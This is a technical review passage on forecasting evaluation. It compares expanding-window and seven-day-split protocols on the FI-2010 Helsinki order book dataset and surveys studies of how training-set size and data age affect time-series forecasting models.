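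## Results on the FI-2010 order book data under two protocols

Few researchers have scored the same deep networks under both expanding-window evaluation and a protocol with a larger training set. The best-known case uses FI-2010, a public dataset of ten days of orders for five shares on the Helsinki stock exchange. Its creators proposed an expanding-window test with nine folds. Deep learning researchers soon added a single chronological split that trains on the first seven days, because the early folds seemed too small for a network. Two groups published scores for their networks under both protocols. Most scores were several points higher on the single split, and one group attributed the difference to the early folds.

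### The order book and the dataset

A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a number of shares at a given price or better. The exchange matches it with an opposite order if it can. Otherwise the order stays in the limit order book until someone accepts the price or the trader cancels. The best bid is the highest price any buyer in the book offers, and the best ask is the lowest price any seller will accept. The average of the two is the mid-price, which researchers commonly use as the share's current value.

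*Benchmark Dataset for Mid-Price Forecasting of Limit Order Book Data* includes a data excerpt that shows how the mid-price moves. On 1 June 2010, the best ask for the steelmaker Outokumpu was 12.63 euros and the best bid was 12.61, for 17 shares, so the mid-price was 12.62. A trader then offered shares at 12.61. This order used up the 17-share bid, and its remaining 291 shares became the new best ask. The best bid fell to 12.60 and the mid-price to 12.605.

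The dataset covers the steelmakers Outokumpu and Rautaruukki, the grocer Kesko, the insurer Sampo and the engineering company Wärtsilä over ten trading days from 1 to 14 June 2010. It includes only events between 10:30 and 18:00, because different rules apply around the opening and the close. This leaves about 4 million orders, cancellations and trades. Every ten successive events form one feature vector of 144 numbers, which gives 394,337 vectors. The first 40 numbers are the prices and volumes of the ten best levels on each side of the book, and many networks use only these.

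Some papers give a different count. *Temporal Attention augmented Bilinear Network for Financial Time-Series Data Analysis* (Tran, Iosifidis and colleagues, 2017) and *Machine Learning for Forecasting Mid Price Movement using Limit Order Book Data* both report 453,975 vectors. The difference may arise because FI-2010 has one version with the auction periods and one without. If so, the published scores do not all come from the same data.

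The task is to predict whether the mid-price will rise, fall or stay about the same. Each label is based on the relative change from the current mid-price to the average mid-price over the next 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 vectors. A change of 0.002 or more in either direction counts as a move, and anything smaller as stationary. Since each vector covers ten events, most papers call these horizons 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100.

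The mix of classes depends on the horizon. Prata, Masi and colleagues (2023) report in *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction* that 63% of the cases are stationary at horizon 10. The three classes are nearly equal at horizon 50, and the stationary share is 25% at horizon 100.

### Two protocols on the same ten days

Setup 1 is the protocol published with the dataset. It follows the earlier ten-block example with one day per block, so fold 1 trains on day 1 alone and fold 9 trains on days 1 to 9. The reported score is the average over the folds.

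Setup 2 trains on days 1 to 7 and tests on days 8 to 10, without refitting. It comes from early papers that applied convolutional and recurrent networks to the data. *DeepLOB* explains that this setup is used because deep networks often need a lot of data to set their weights.

Setup 2 trains on days 1 to 7 and tests on days 8 to 10. Fold 7 of Setup 1 trains on the same seven days and tests on day 8, so the two protocols share a model. Folds 8 and 9 train on more data than Setup 2 and test on days 9 and 10. The training set averages five days across the folds of Setup 1, compared with seven days in Setup 2.

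*TensorLOB* (Gu and Mandic, 2026) reports sample counts from which the number of vectors in each period can be worked out. It splits the seven training days into 203,701 training and 50,851 validation examples, and has 139,488 test examples. Each example covers 100 consecutive vectors, so each part loses its first 99. Adding these back gives 254,750 vectors for days 1 to 7 and 139,587 for days 8 to 10, which add up to exactly 394,337. The last three days therefore averaged about 28% more vectors per day than the first seven. A typical day has about 39,000 vectors, so even fold 1 is not tiny. But neighbouring vectors resemble each other and their labels overlap, so the number of independent examples is much smaller.

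### Scores in both setups

Tran and colleagues designed small networks for this task. Their bilinear layer keeps the input as a table, with 40 rows of prices and volumes and ten columns of time steps. One set of weights combines the rows and another combines the columns. This takes far fewer weights than an ordinary layer, which flattens the input into one list and gives every number its own weights. Network A has no hidden layer, B has one and C has two. BL marks the plain version, and TABL marks a version whose last layer also learns which time steps to weight most heavily.

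DeepLOB is deeper than C(TABL) and has about 60,000 weights, compared with roughly 11,000. Its convolutional layers combine prices and volumes within each level of the book, then across levels. Filters of several lengths then detect patterns over time, and an LSTM layer processes the sequence of these patterns.

The table gives F1 scores in percent, so higher is better.

| Network | Horizon 10, Setup 1 | Horizon 10, Setup 2 | Change | Horizon 50, Setup 1 | Horizon 50, Setup 2 | Change |
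|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(BL) | 43.05 | 29.47 | −13.58 | 44.51 | 49.58 | +5.07 |
| A(TABL) | 56.50 | 56.03 | −0.47 | 53.00 | 55.87 | +2.87 |
| B(BL) | 65.59 | 67.71 | +2.12 | 67.16 | 69.40 | +2.24 |
| B(TABL) | 67.12 | 69.20 | +2.08 | 68.84 | 73.64 | +4.80 |
| C(BL) | 71.33 | 75.01 | +3.68 | 73.79 | 77.40 | +3.61 |
| C(TABL) | 72.84 | 77.63 | +4.79 | 74.32 | 78.44 | +4.12 |
| DeepLOB | 77.66 | 83.40 | +5.74 | 74.96 | 80.35 | +5.39 |

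At horizon 10, the gain from Setup 2 grows with network depth. The score falls without a hidden layer, rises by about 2 points with one and by about 4 or 5 with two, and rises most for DeepLOB. This would be expected if the larger networks have steeper learning curves. At horizon 50, the pattern mostly disappears. All seven networks improve, and A(BL), the simplest, has the second-largest gain, after DeepLOB.

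A(BL) also has the oddest result, an accuracy of 29% in Setup 2 at horizon 10. A model that always predicts "stationary" would be right more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues weight the training loss so that mistakes on the rarer classes count more. This probably leads a weak model to predict too many rises and falls, which lowers its accuracy most on days when the price seldom moves.

### How much the early folds explain

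*DeepLOB* attributes its lower scores in Setup 1 to the first few folds, which have only one or two days of training data: "we observe worse performance in the first few days". This is plausible, but readers can't check it because the paper reports only nine-fold averages for Setup 1.

A rough calculation suggests that training size is not the only cause of the gap between the two setups. At horizon 10, DeepLOB's average error (100 minus F1) in Setup 1 is 1.35 times its error in Setup 2. If all days have the same size and difficulty, and error follows a power law in training size, then training size alone could produce this ratio only with an exponent of at least 0.46. At horizon 50, the exponent would have to be at least 0.39. These minimums assume that the error would fall to zero with unlimited data, and any error that more data can't remove would require an even steeper curve. Hestness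 and colleagues measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 in other fields, though order book data may behave differently.

A standard deviation over the folds would also help, because it limits how much a few bad folds can lower an average. *Benchmark Dataset for Mid-Price Forecasting of Limit Order Book Data* gives one for each score of its two baseline models, but the tables for DeepLOB and the bilinear networks have only the means. If nine scores have a standard deviation of $s$, leaving out any three of them can raise the mean by at most $0.71s$, and leaving out one by at most $0.35s$. DeepLOB's standard deviation would therefore have to be at least 8 points for the first three folds to pull its average down by 5.7 points, and at least 16 for fold 1 alone to do so.

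The closest published comparison has a much smaller spread. *Machine Learning for Forecasting Mid Price Movement using Limit Order Book Data* tests a network with two hidden layers on the same nine folds, with eight kinds of input and three horizons. The standard deviation of its macro F1 across folds was at most 3.3 points, so leaving out the first three folds could have raised its average by at most 2.3 points. Another network in the study, whose single hidden layer is not trained, had standard deviations of up to 11 points. Since spread varies this much between networks, DeepLOB's could be large or small.

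Setup 1 tests on days 2 to 10 and Setup 2 only on days 8 to 10, which were unusually calm. When Gu and Mandic retrained older networks in Setup 2, several predicted "stationary" every time. At horizon 10 these networks had an accuracy of 70.7%, so 70.7% of the cases on those three days must be stationary. The share in Setup 1 is about 64%, judging by a baseline model in *Benchmark Dataset for Mid-Price Forecasting of Limit Order Book Data* that predicted "stationary" almost every time and had an average accuracy of 63.7%.

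The effect of a calmer test period depends on how researchers average F1 over the classes. Tran and colleagues use macro F1, which gives every class equal weight, whereas weighted F1 weights each class by its number of cases. Gu and Mandic point out that weighted recall always equals accuracy. *DeepLOB* reports equal recall and accuracy for its network in every FI-2010 result, so its F1 is very probably weighted.

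Suppose a model has the same error rates every day. It correctly identifies 80% of stationary cases and labels 10% as rises and 10% as falls. It correctly identifies 71% of rises and falls and labels 24% of them as stationary. If the stationary share goes from 63.7% to 70.7%, the model's macro F1 drops from 72.4 to 70.3, because false alarms make up a larger share of its predicted rises and falls. Its weighted F1 rises from 77.0 to 78.1.

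The calmer days would thus have raised DeepLOB's score by perhaps one point and lowered C(TABL)'s by perhaps two, yet C(TABL) gained 4.8 points at horizon 10. The bilinear networks are therefore better evidence than DeepLOB that something other than the class mix favours Setup 2. The extra training data are the obvious candidate, though days 8 to 10 may have been easier in some other way.

Setup 1 gives each test day the same weight in its average, while Setup 2 pools three test days, so a busy day counts for more. Tran and colleagues also average five training runs in Setup 2, which reduces the effect of the random starting weights, but all five runs use the same three test days. Setup 2 is also at a disadvantage because its model predicts days 9 and 10 without having trained on day 8, while folds 8 and 9 of Setup 1 have the newer data.

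Small early training sets probably lower the nine-fold average, as *DeepLOB* claims, but the published results don't show how much of the 5 or 6 point difference they account for. Neither group published the average of folds 7 to 9, which would be a much better comparison because it covers the same test days as Setup 2 with at least as much training data. If the early folds explain the whole difference, this average should be at least as high as the Setup 2 score. An even cleaner test would keep the test days fixed and vary only the training data.

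### Whether the ranking changes

On FI-2010, unlike in the invented ten-block example, the early folds did not make a simple model look better than a deep one. At horizon 10 in Setup 1, the best older method, a weighted multilinear regression, had an F1 of 47.87, and ridge regression had 41.00. C(TABL) was about 25 points ahead of the best older method, even though its average includes the folds with one or two training days. At horizon 50, it was 28 points ahead.

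These older scores come from several papers, and some are inconsistent. The table in Tran and colleagues gives one linear method an accuracy of 86.08% and an average recall of 40.81%. If about 64% of the cases are stationary, a model with 86% accuracy must have an average recall of at least 74%. The paper behind that entry must have used another formula for accuracy or data with a different class mix. The networks' lead is too large for such inconsistencies to reverse, but a difference of a few points between entries from different papers means little.

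*Machine Learning for Forecasting Mid Price Movement using Limit Order Book Data* gives a fairer comparison because it uses one set of labels and folds. It compares a linear support vector machine with a network that has two hidden layers of 512 units. On its largest input, the network has more than 600,000 weights, while fold 1 has only around 45,000 training vectors. With the best input for each model, the network still had the higher macro F1, averaged over nine folds, at all three horizons. It scored 48.75 against 45.44 at the shortest horizon, 56.06 against 50.68 at the middle one, and 52.03 against 49.25 at the longest. The small early folds may have narrowed the network's lead.

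The ranking of the strongest networks is less clear. At horizon 10, DeepLOB's F1 is 4.8 points higher than C(TABL)'s in Setup 1 and 5.8 points higher in Setup 2, but the two models' scores are probably different kinds of F1. In Setup 1, the weighted F1 of the invented model above is 4.6 points higher than its macro F1, so the choice of average alone could produce a lead of about this size. At horizon 50, where the classes are nearly balanced and the two kinds of F1 are almost equal, DeepLOB leads by only 0.6 points in Setup 1 and 1.9 in Setup 2.

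Accuracy is defined the same way for both networks, and at horizon 10 their order does change between setups. DeepLOB leads in Setup 1, 78.91% to 78.01%, and C(TABL) leads in Setup 2, 84.70% to 84.47%. The smaller network gained more from the larger training set, the opposite of what one would expect from the early-fold explanation. However, the differences are under one percentage point and may be noise. At horizon 50, DeepLOB has the higher accuracy in both setups.

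The two setups can't be merged into a single ranking, because only DeepLOB and the bilinear networks have scores in both. Ridge regression, discriminant analysis and the multilinear regressions have scores only in Setup 1. The support vector machine, the multilayer perceptron and the earlier convolutional and LSTM networks have scores only in Setup 2. At horizon 10, the LSTM's F1 of 66.33 in Setup 2 is about 18 points higher than the 47.87 of the best older method in Setup 1. Some of that gap may come from the protocol, and there is no way to tell how much. The networks with hidden layers that were scored in both setups did between 2 and 6 points better in Setup 2.

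### Evidence from all nine folds

Hedges (2026), in *The Inference-Compute Frontier for Limit Order Book Prediction*, reports results that bear directly on fold 1. Hedges studies how the loss falls as a model uses more computation per prediction. For each fold and each of the five horizons, Hedges trained 56 fairly simple models, mostly decision trees and tree ensembles. The curve through the best losses at each level of computation has the same formula as the power-law learning curve, with the number of operations per prediction in place of the amount of training data.

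Hedges then used the curves to predict the test loss of larger neural networks that had played no part in the fitting. These networks alternate between combining features and combining time steps, and their three sizes take the last 64, 128 or 256 vectors as input. Across all 135 predictions (nine folds, five horizons and three sizes), the curves explained about 73% of the variation in the networks' losses ($R^2 = 0.731$). Without fold 1, the $R^2$ was 0.838. Hedges chose to exclude fold 1 after looking at it and calls the exclusion exploratory.

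The curves' published root-mean-square error was 0.082 over all nine folds and 0.056 over folds 2 to 9. This implies an error of about 0.19 in fold 1, more than three times the error over the other folds. Fold 1 has 15 of the 135 predictions but accounts for nearly 60% of the total squared error.

Almost all of the error in fold 1 came from the two larger sizes. The typical error in that fold works out at about 0.06 for the smallest networks and about 0.23 for the other ten. The curves had predicted that the larger networks would do better than the smallest, but they did much worse. Hedges also reports results for only those networks that improved on every smaller one in the same fold and at the same horizon. The smallest network always qualifies because there is none below it. Only five networks qualified in fold 1, one for each horizon, so neither larger size ever beat the smallest.

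This is the best evidence from FI-2010 that fold 1 is a special case for large networks, but it has limits. The larger networks rarely beat the smallest one in the other eight folds either, so fold 1 differs mainly in how badly they did. Hedges trained each network only once, with the same settings in every fold, and different settings might have helped the large networks in fold 1. The last fifth of each training set served as validation data, leaving about 0.8 of a day in fold 1 for fitting the weights. Hedges also selected the simple models by their validation loss in fold 1, so those models suited a small training set. Among the networks that did improve on the smaller ones, leaving out fold 1 changed the $R^2$ only from 0.934 to 0.941.

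### The seven-day split becomes the standard

Most later papers on FI-2010 use Setup 2, in which models are trained on days 1 to 7 and tested on days 8 to 10. Even Hedges switches to this split to compare accuracy with published results. According to Hedges, the published scores of TLOB, an attention-based network that Berti and Kasneci introduced in 2025, also come from this split. Gu and Mandic call Setup 2 "the standard setting in the benchmark", although the dataset's creators proposed the nine folds.

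Prata and colleagues retrained 15 deep models in Setup 2 and write that the 13 papers behind most of them used this split. At least one of the 13, *Deep Adaptive Input Normalization*, instead reports averages over nine folds. Prata and colleagues compare its claimed F1 of 66.8 with the 55.6 they got in their own test, and count the difference against the model's robustness. Part of the difference may come from the change of protocol, and part from their use of 40 input features instead of the original 144.

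Retraining changed the scores as much as the choice of setup did. Averaged over the horizons, F1 fell from a claimed 78.9 to 71.4 for DeepLOB and from a claimed 74.3 to 69.6 for C(TABL). Prata and colleagues suggest that missing code and unreported settings may explain the drops. About half of the runs in their search for good settings failed to learn anything useful.

Gu and Mandic found an even larger effect. They trained all their networks with the same recipe, and at horizon 10 C(TABL) predicted only "stationary" in all three runs. Its accuracy was 70.7%, compared with the 84.70% that Tran and colleagues had reported on the same test days. DeepLOB had a weighted F1 of 79.2, compared with the original 83.40. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, had 75.4, better than most of the retrained networks. Seven days of training data evidently do not guarantee that a network will beat a simpler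 model, and the training recipe can matter more than two additional days of data.

Setup 2 also has a weakness, because researchers have compared models on the same three test days since 2017. Part of a model's high score may therefore come from choices that happened to suit those days. To test this, Prata and colleagues built two new datasets from six American shares. Each dataset covered ten days, with six for training, two for validation and two for testing. The new datasets had about three times as many events as FI-2010. The best model on FI-2010, a version of C(TABL) with an extra normalisation layer, had an F1 of 82.6 there but 61.2 on data from July 2021 and 59.2 on data from February 2022. Prata and colleagues suspect that the best models overfit FI-2010, but add that the American market is more efficient and harder to predict.

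### A longer record and unseen shares

With a longer record, a researcher can avoid small training sets without limiting the test to three days. *DeepLOB* also trains and tests its network on a year of London Stock Exchange data from 2017. The data contain more than 134 million samples from five heavily traded shares: Lloyds, Barclays, Tesco, BT and Vodafone. The first six months were used for training, the next three for validation, and the last three for testing. If the samples were spread evenly over the year, the training set had about 67 million, some 260 times as many as the seven days of Setup 2.

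The London scores were nevertheless lower than those on FI-2010. The F1 was 70.15 at horizon 20, compared with 72.82 in Setup 2, and 63.49 at horizon 50, compared with 80.35. The London data come from a more active market and their labels use a different smoothing rule, so we can infer little about the network itself from the comparison. It does show that the difficulty of a test can matter more than the amount of training data. Unlike the FI-2010 test, the London test could measure whether the network stayed accurate over time. Daily accuracy varied little over the three months, even without refitting.

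Another way to give every model a large training set is to hold out a share instead of a period. *Machine Learning for Forecasting Mid Price Movement using Limit Order Book Data* does this with the five Finnish shares. Each model trains on all ten days of four shares and is tested on the fifth, and each share is the test set once. There are no early folds, so every model trains on 40 share-days (one share on one day), compared with an average of 25 in the nine-fold test.

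Scores were lower in the held-out-share test, despite its larger training sets. The two-layer network's best macro F1 was 46.05 at the shortest horizon, 52.12 at the middle one and 50.36 at the longest, between 1.7 and 3.9 points below its nine-fold averages. For this network, predicting an unfamiliar share was harder than predicting a familiar one from fewer days. The held-out-share test can also leak later market-wide movements into training, because the model trains on other shares from the same ten days, including days after the one it predicts.

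The London study avoids this problem by testing on both new shares and a later period. Without further training, the network predicted price movements for five shares it had not been trained on (HSBC, Glencore, Centrica, BP and ITV) over the same last three months. Its F1 at horizon 20 was 68.48, which was 1.7 points lower than on the shares it was trained on. At horizon 50 it was 0.7 points lower, and at horizon 100 it was slightly higher.

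## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

The two protocols on FI-2010 differ in test days and averaging as well as training size, so the gap between their results doesn't isolate how much the small early folds hurt a network's performance. Several groups have deliberately varied the training size and found that it matters a great deal for series of a few hundred observations. For deep networks on longer records, more data mostly gave small gains, and in some studies a longer history made the forecasts worse.

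### The dispute over short monthly series

In 2018 Spyros Makridakis, Evangelos Spiliotis and Vassilios Assimakopoulos compared statistical and machine learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition. The statistical methods included ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which forecast from weighted combinations of past values and past errors. The machine learning methods included a multilayer perceptron, an LSTM, nearest neighbours and Gaussian processes. The statistical methods were consistently more accurate. Most of the machine learning methods did not even beat a seasonal random walk, which repeats the value from the same month a year earlier.

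Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, attributed the poor results of machine learning methods in Makridakis and colleagues' comparison to the short length of the series. The M3 series had about 118 observations on average and 144 at most. Makridakis and colleagues held back the last 18 months of each series for testing, so their largest training set had 126 months. A flexible method can easily fit noise in so little data.

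Cerqueira and colleagues collected 90 time series from fields such as healthcare, physics and economics, each with at least 1,000 observations, and cut them all to 1,000. They compared five statistical methods (ARIMA, exponential smoothing, Theta, Tbats and the seasonal random walk) with five machine learning methods (a rule-based regression model, a random forest, a Gaussian process, regression splines and a regularised linear regression). Each machine learning method predicted the next value from the previous ten.

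The researchers used an expanding window that grew by one observation at a time. They trained all ten methods on the first 18 observations of each series, forecast the 19th, ranked the methods by their error, and averaged the ranks over the 90 series. They then repeated this with 19 training observations, and so on to the end, which gave 982 training sizes. Ranking the methods on the same test point removes most of the effect of how hard that point is to forecast. Because the series are unrelated, a turbulent stretch in one of them hardly changes the average.

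With one-step forecasts, the statistical methods did better when the training sets were small, and the machine learning methods did better as the sets grew. Cerqueira and colleagues marked 144 observations on their plots and found that the statistical methods did better below that size. The mark is the length of the longest M3 series, not an estimate of where the curves cross, and any crossing point read from smoothed ranks would be approximate. The machine learning methods also started at a disadvantage, because a model that predicts from ten past values has only eight training examples in a series of 18 observations.

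For forecasts of the next 18 values, the statistical methods were again more accurate with small training sets. The two groups performed about equally with more data, and machine learning never gained a clear lead. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that this harder task may need more than 1,000 observations. They also suggest that their method of making long forecasts, in which the model uses its own predictions as inputs, may be a reason.

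The crossing is barely visible in the average ranks over the whole run. With one-step forecasts, the rule-based model had the best average rank, 5.11, followed by ARIMA with 5.26. Random placement would give an average of 5.5, and eight of the ten methods lay between 5.11 and 5.54. These averages don't show that the statistical methods led at the start, partly because training sets of up to 144 observations make up only 13% of the run. With 18-step forecasts, ARIMA came first at 4.77 and the rule-based model second at 4.95. The machine learning group averaged 5.32 and the statistical group 5.68, but most of that difference comes from the seasonal random walk, without which the statistical group averages 5.36.

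None of the ten methods in the reply was a neural network, which is an important gap because Makridakis and colleagues had tested several networks and found that they performed poorly. Cerqueira and colleagues showed that random forests and similar methods recover with more data, but a network with thousands of weights might need far more than 1,000 observations to do the same. They also counted a linear regression as machine learning, so their comparison does not cleanly separate simple models from flexible ones.

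### Keeping the test period fixed

To isolate the effect of training size, a researcher can fix the test period and extend the training data backwards. In the ten-block example, block 10 would always be the test block. One model would train on block 9 alone, the next on blocks 8 and 9, and the last on blocks 1 to 9. All nine models are tested on the same data, and each training set ends right before the test begins, as it would in real use.

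Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, varied the amount of training data on 23 forecasting tasks from six domains. They mainly study forecasters pretrained on other series, but for comparison they also trained two ordinary networks from scratch on each task. DLinear splits its input into a trend and a remainder and applies a single linear layer to each. PatchTST is a transformer that processes the series in short segments. Both networks forecast from the previous 96 values and were trained on the last 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 observations before the test period.

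The score was the absolute error divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast, so a score below 1 beats the naive method. Both networks improved with every extension of the history, whether they forecast 96, 192 or 336 steps ahead. At 96 steps, going from 1,024 to 8,192 observations cut DLinear's score from 1.042 to 0.931 (11%) and PatchTST's from 0.885 to 0.833 (6%). These gains are modest for eight times as much data, but scores varied by about half a percent or less between random starting weights, which is too little to explain them.

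The transformer therefore led at both ends of the range, and the linear model had the steeper curve, which is the opposite of what is usually expected. This may be partly because each network trained on all the series in its task at once. A history of 1,024 observations per series can then supply many more than 1,024 training examples, possibly enough to take PatchTST past the steep part of its curve.

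A follow-up experiment varied both the length of the training history and the number of past values the network uses for each forecast. Doubling the history from 4,096 to 8,192 observations improved DLinear and PatchTST by 2% at most. Lengthening the input from 96 to 512 values improved DLinear by about 15% and PatchTST by 5 to 7%.

The training recipe also had a large effect on the scores. With 96 input values and 8,192 training observations, DLinear scored 1.040 in the follow-up, compared with 0.931 in the main experiment. In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues used validation data to choose the number of epochs and then retrained on the whole record, including the validation data. In the follow-up, they skipped the retraining and gave every configuration the same number of weight updates. The difference of 0.109 is about as large as the gain from eight times as much data.

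### A measured crossing between a linear model and a transformer

In real series, older data may follow different patterns from recent data. Dai and colleagues avoided this by generating artificial series whose rules never change. In one, each value depends weakly on the previous value. In another, it depends on the value eight steps back, and in a third, only on the sign of the previous value. They trained DLinear and a compact PatchTST on 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 observations, then compared the forecasts with the best possible ones, which are known exactly for artificial data. The errors below are again relative to a naive forecast.

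| Process | Model | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous value | DLinear | 0.279 | 0.162 | 0.126 |
| Previous value | PatchTST | 0.326 | 0.148 | 0.096 |
| Eight steps back | DLinear | 0.325 | 0.177 | 0.122 |
| Eight steps back | PatchTST | 0.346 | 0.141 | 0.100 |
| Sign of previous value | DLinear | 0.352 | 0.253 | 0.228 |
| Sign of previous value | PatchTST | 0.371 | 0.204 | 0.187 |

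The linear model, DLinear, is better on all three processes with 1,024 observations, and the transformer, PatchTST, is better with 4,096 or more. These measurements on a real network show the same pattern as the invented ten-block example, even on the first two processes, whose true rules are linear. On the first process, DLinear has a slightly lower error averaged over the three sizes (0.1891 against 0.1898), although PatchTST's error is 24% lower with the most data.

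These errors exclude the part of each value that the past cannot predict, which accounts for at least 91% of the variance. An ordinary test score would include that noise, making the crossing much harder to see. The same is probably true of financial returns, where the predictable share is also small.

### Learning curves on standard benchmarks

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting*, measured learning curves on public datasets of electricity, weather, traffic and exchange rates. They trained linear models, multilayer perceptrons, the transformer iTransformer and the convolutional network ModernTCN on increasing fractions of each training set, and always forecast 192 steps ahead on the same test data. The test error followed a power law plus a constant, a formula that other researchers also use for learning curves. On four datasets where they compared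 formulas, this one fitted better than a power law without the constant, a logarithm or a quadratic curve, even after a penalty for its extra parameter.

Their theory gives two reasons why a network may need a lot of data. It treats a network as a set of $N$ linear pieces, each covering a region of the input space. With plenty of data, the excess error from noise is proportional to

$$\frac{N\,d}{D},$$

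where $D$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. A bigger network therefore pays more for the same noise. With scarce data, the network in effect copies the nearest training example, and the excess error shrinks only as $D^{-2/d}$. If $d$ is 10, doubling the data then removes just 13% of the excess. In the experiments, widening ModernTCN on a small electricity dataset led to overfitting, as the theory predicts.

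Training windows overlap, so there are far fewer independent examples than windows, as on FI-2010. Shi and colleagues estimate that the number of independent examples is roughly the number of windows divided by the window length. One of their hourly electricity datasets has 8,545 training windows. With an input of 336 hours, it has only about 25 independent examples for each variable.

The best input length grows with the amount of training data. A longer input gives the network more information about the current state of the series, but it also raises $d$, which a small training set can't support. Choosing one input length on the full training period and using it in every fold therefore makes the early folds harder.

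### Scaling laws for large models

Researchers who train large general-purpose forecasters have fitted curves over a much wider range of training-set sizes. Edwards, Alvey and colleagues (*Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models*, 2024) assembled about 8 billion data points from 38 sources, including climate records, building energy use, road traffic, share prices and audio. They trained a transformer with about 20 million weights on different fractions of it and found a power law across four orders of magnitude in data size.

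The exponent for the squared error was 0.062, so doubling the data lowers the error by about 4% and ten times the data lowers it by 13%. The exponent was 0.027 for a score based on the whole range of predicted outcomes. It was 0.188 for the log-likelihood, but the researchers had to add a constant to keep that measure positive, and they note that this can change the slope. *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) also reports power laws for transformers, and its fits suggest that a larger model may help more than additional data.

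Edwards and colleagues tested on series held out of training rather than on later periods, so drift has little effect on their scaling curve. They saw clear scaling only when each source's share of the data stayed the same at every training-set size. An expanding window does not guarantee this, because each new block can bring conditions that earlier blocks lacked.

The measured slopes allow a rough estimate of how much the average error across folds would exceed the error of the last fold. The table below assumes nine folds, trained on one to nine equal blocks of data, and an error that follows a pure power law between the measured training-set sizes.

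| Model and data | Exponent | Fold average ÷ last fold |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, 23 real tasks | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| DLinear, 23 real tasks | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| Large transformer, 38 sources, squared error | 0.06 | 1.05 |
| DLinear, artificial series (previous value) | 0.38 | 1.39 |
| PatchTST, artificial series (previous value) | 0.59 | 1.72 |

On real data, the fold average would overstate the final error by 2 to 5%. The much larger ratios for the artificial series apply only to the avoidable part of the error. An exponent of about 0.4 or more was needed to produce DeepLOB's gap between the two FI-2010 protocols, which is far steeper than any real-data slope in the table. The comparison is loose because F1 is a different measure and the networks differ. The real-data slopes were also measured only from 1,024 observations per series upward, and an evaluation with 100 observations in its first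 fold would begin on a steeper part of the curve.

### Studies in which more history did not help

Lazcano, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2024), in *Walking Back the Data Quantity Assumption to Improve Time Series Prediction*, extended the training window backwards on four series: gold, oil, Apple shares and Spanish electricity prices. They began with the most recent half of each series and added earlier data, a tenth of the series at a time, until they had all of it. At every step they trained a multilayer perceptron, an LSTM and a transformer. The smallest training set had 740 daily gold prices and the largest had 27,686 electricity prices.

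More data helped on oil, where the transformer's root mean squared error fell from 6.87 to 4.60. On electricity prices, all three networks had their lowest error with the shortest window, and the perceptron's error rose from 10.71 to 12.91 with the full series. On Apple shares, the LSTM's error rose from 11.08 to 75.27 with more data. Lazcano and colleagues conclude that more observations don't guarantee better forecasts.

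The design doesn't support that conclusion for electricity. At each step the researchers split the window at random into training and test data, so the test set changed whenever the window grew. The perceptron's error rose even as the share of variance it explained rose from 84% to 88%, which can happen only if the test prices became more variable. All three networks explained more of the variation with more data, but their published scores imply that the test also became harder, as the variance of the test prices nearly doubled from about 740 to about 1,400.

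The LSTM's failure on the Apple data was probably not caused by too little training data. With the full history, it predicted far worse than a constant equal to the mean price, while the perceptron explained 99% of the variance on the same data. The random split also leaks later prices into training, so even the good scores are weak evidence of forecasting ability.

*Which Past Matters?* (Chalvatzis, 2026) used the same test period for every training length. It forecast the returns of up to 1,000 American shares over the next 5 to 120 minutes, using a small transformer that compares shares with one another at a single moment. Chalvatzis refitted the model every month from January 2025 to October 2026 on the latest 6, 12 or 24 consecutive months, plus two more recent months that had served as validation data. The score is the correlation, in percent, between the predicted and actual rankings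 of the shares, so higher is better.

| Forecast horizon | 6 months of training | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.35 | 1.21 | 1.06 |
| 10 minutes | 1.25 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 15 minutes | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 20 minutes | 1.07 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| 25 minutes | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| 30 minutes | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 60 minutes | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 120 minutes | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

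The longest history did not give the best score at any of the eight horizons. This evidence is weak, because Chalvatzis trained each model with a single set of starting weights and the scores vary widely over time. An average of all the models in the study scored 3.72 at the 5-minute horizon in the first half of 2025 and 0.28 in the second half, a far larger change than any difference between training lengths. Even the shortest history, eight months of half-hourly forecasts, contains about 2,000 snapshots of the market, each with nearly 1,000 shares, so the study provides little evidence about folds that are short of data.

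### Longer histories are also older

Fixing the test period removes its difficulty from the comparison, but it can't separate the amount of training data from its age. In the notation used earlier for the parts of a fold's score, going from a training set of $n_1$ observations to a longer one of $n_2$ changes the expected score by

$$[e(n_2) - e(n_1)] + [g(n_2) - g(n_1)].$$

The first bracket is the gain from having more data, and the second is the loss from including data from a time when the patterns may have been different. The experiment measures only their sum. If the older data make the model's predictions worse, the experiment underestimates the gain that additional recent data would have given.

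A simple case shows when old data pay off. Suppose a model forecasts the mean of a series with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the true mean shifted by $\delta$ at some point in the past. There are $n_{\text{old}}$ observations from before the shift and $n_{\text{new}}$ from after it. Using all of them gives a smaller expected squared error than using only the new ones when

$$\delta^2 < \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}\right).$$

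With 20 observations on each side of the shift, the old data help unless the mean moved by more than 0.32 standard deviations. With 500 on each side, they hurt once the shift exceeds 0.063 standard deviations. An early fold can therefore gain from almost any extra data, while a late fold in the same evaluation may do better without its oldest blocks.

Keeping the oldest data instead reverses the bias. Shi and colleagues always used the first part of the training period, so their small training sets ended long before the test began, and each extension brought newer data as well as more. Drift would then make the gain from extra data look too large. They checked for this on the weather dataset by training a linear model four times, each time on a tenth of the data from a different point in the record. The squared error stayed between 0.221 and 0.223, so age hardly mattered there. But one linear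 model on weather records is weak evidence about markets or retail sales.

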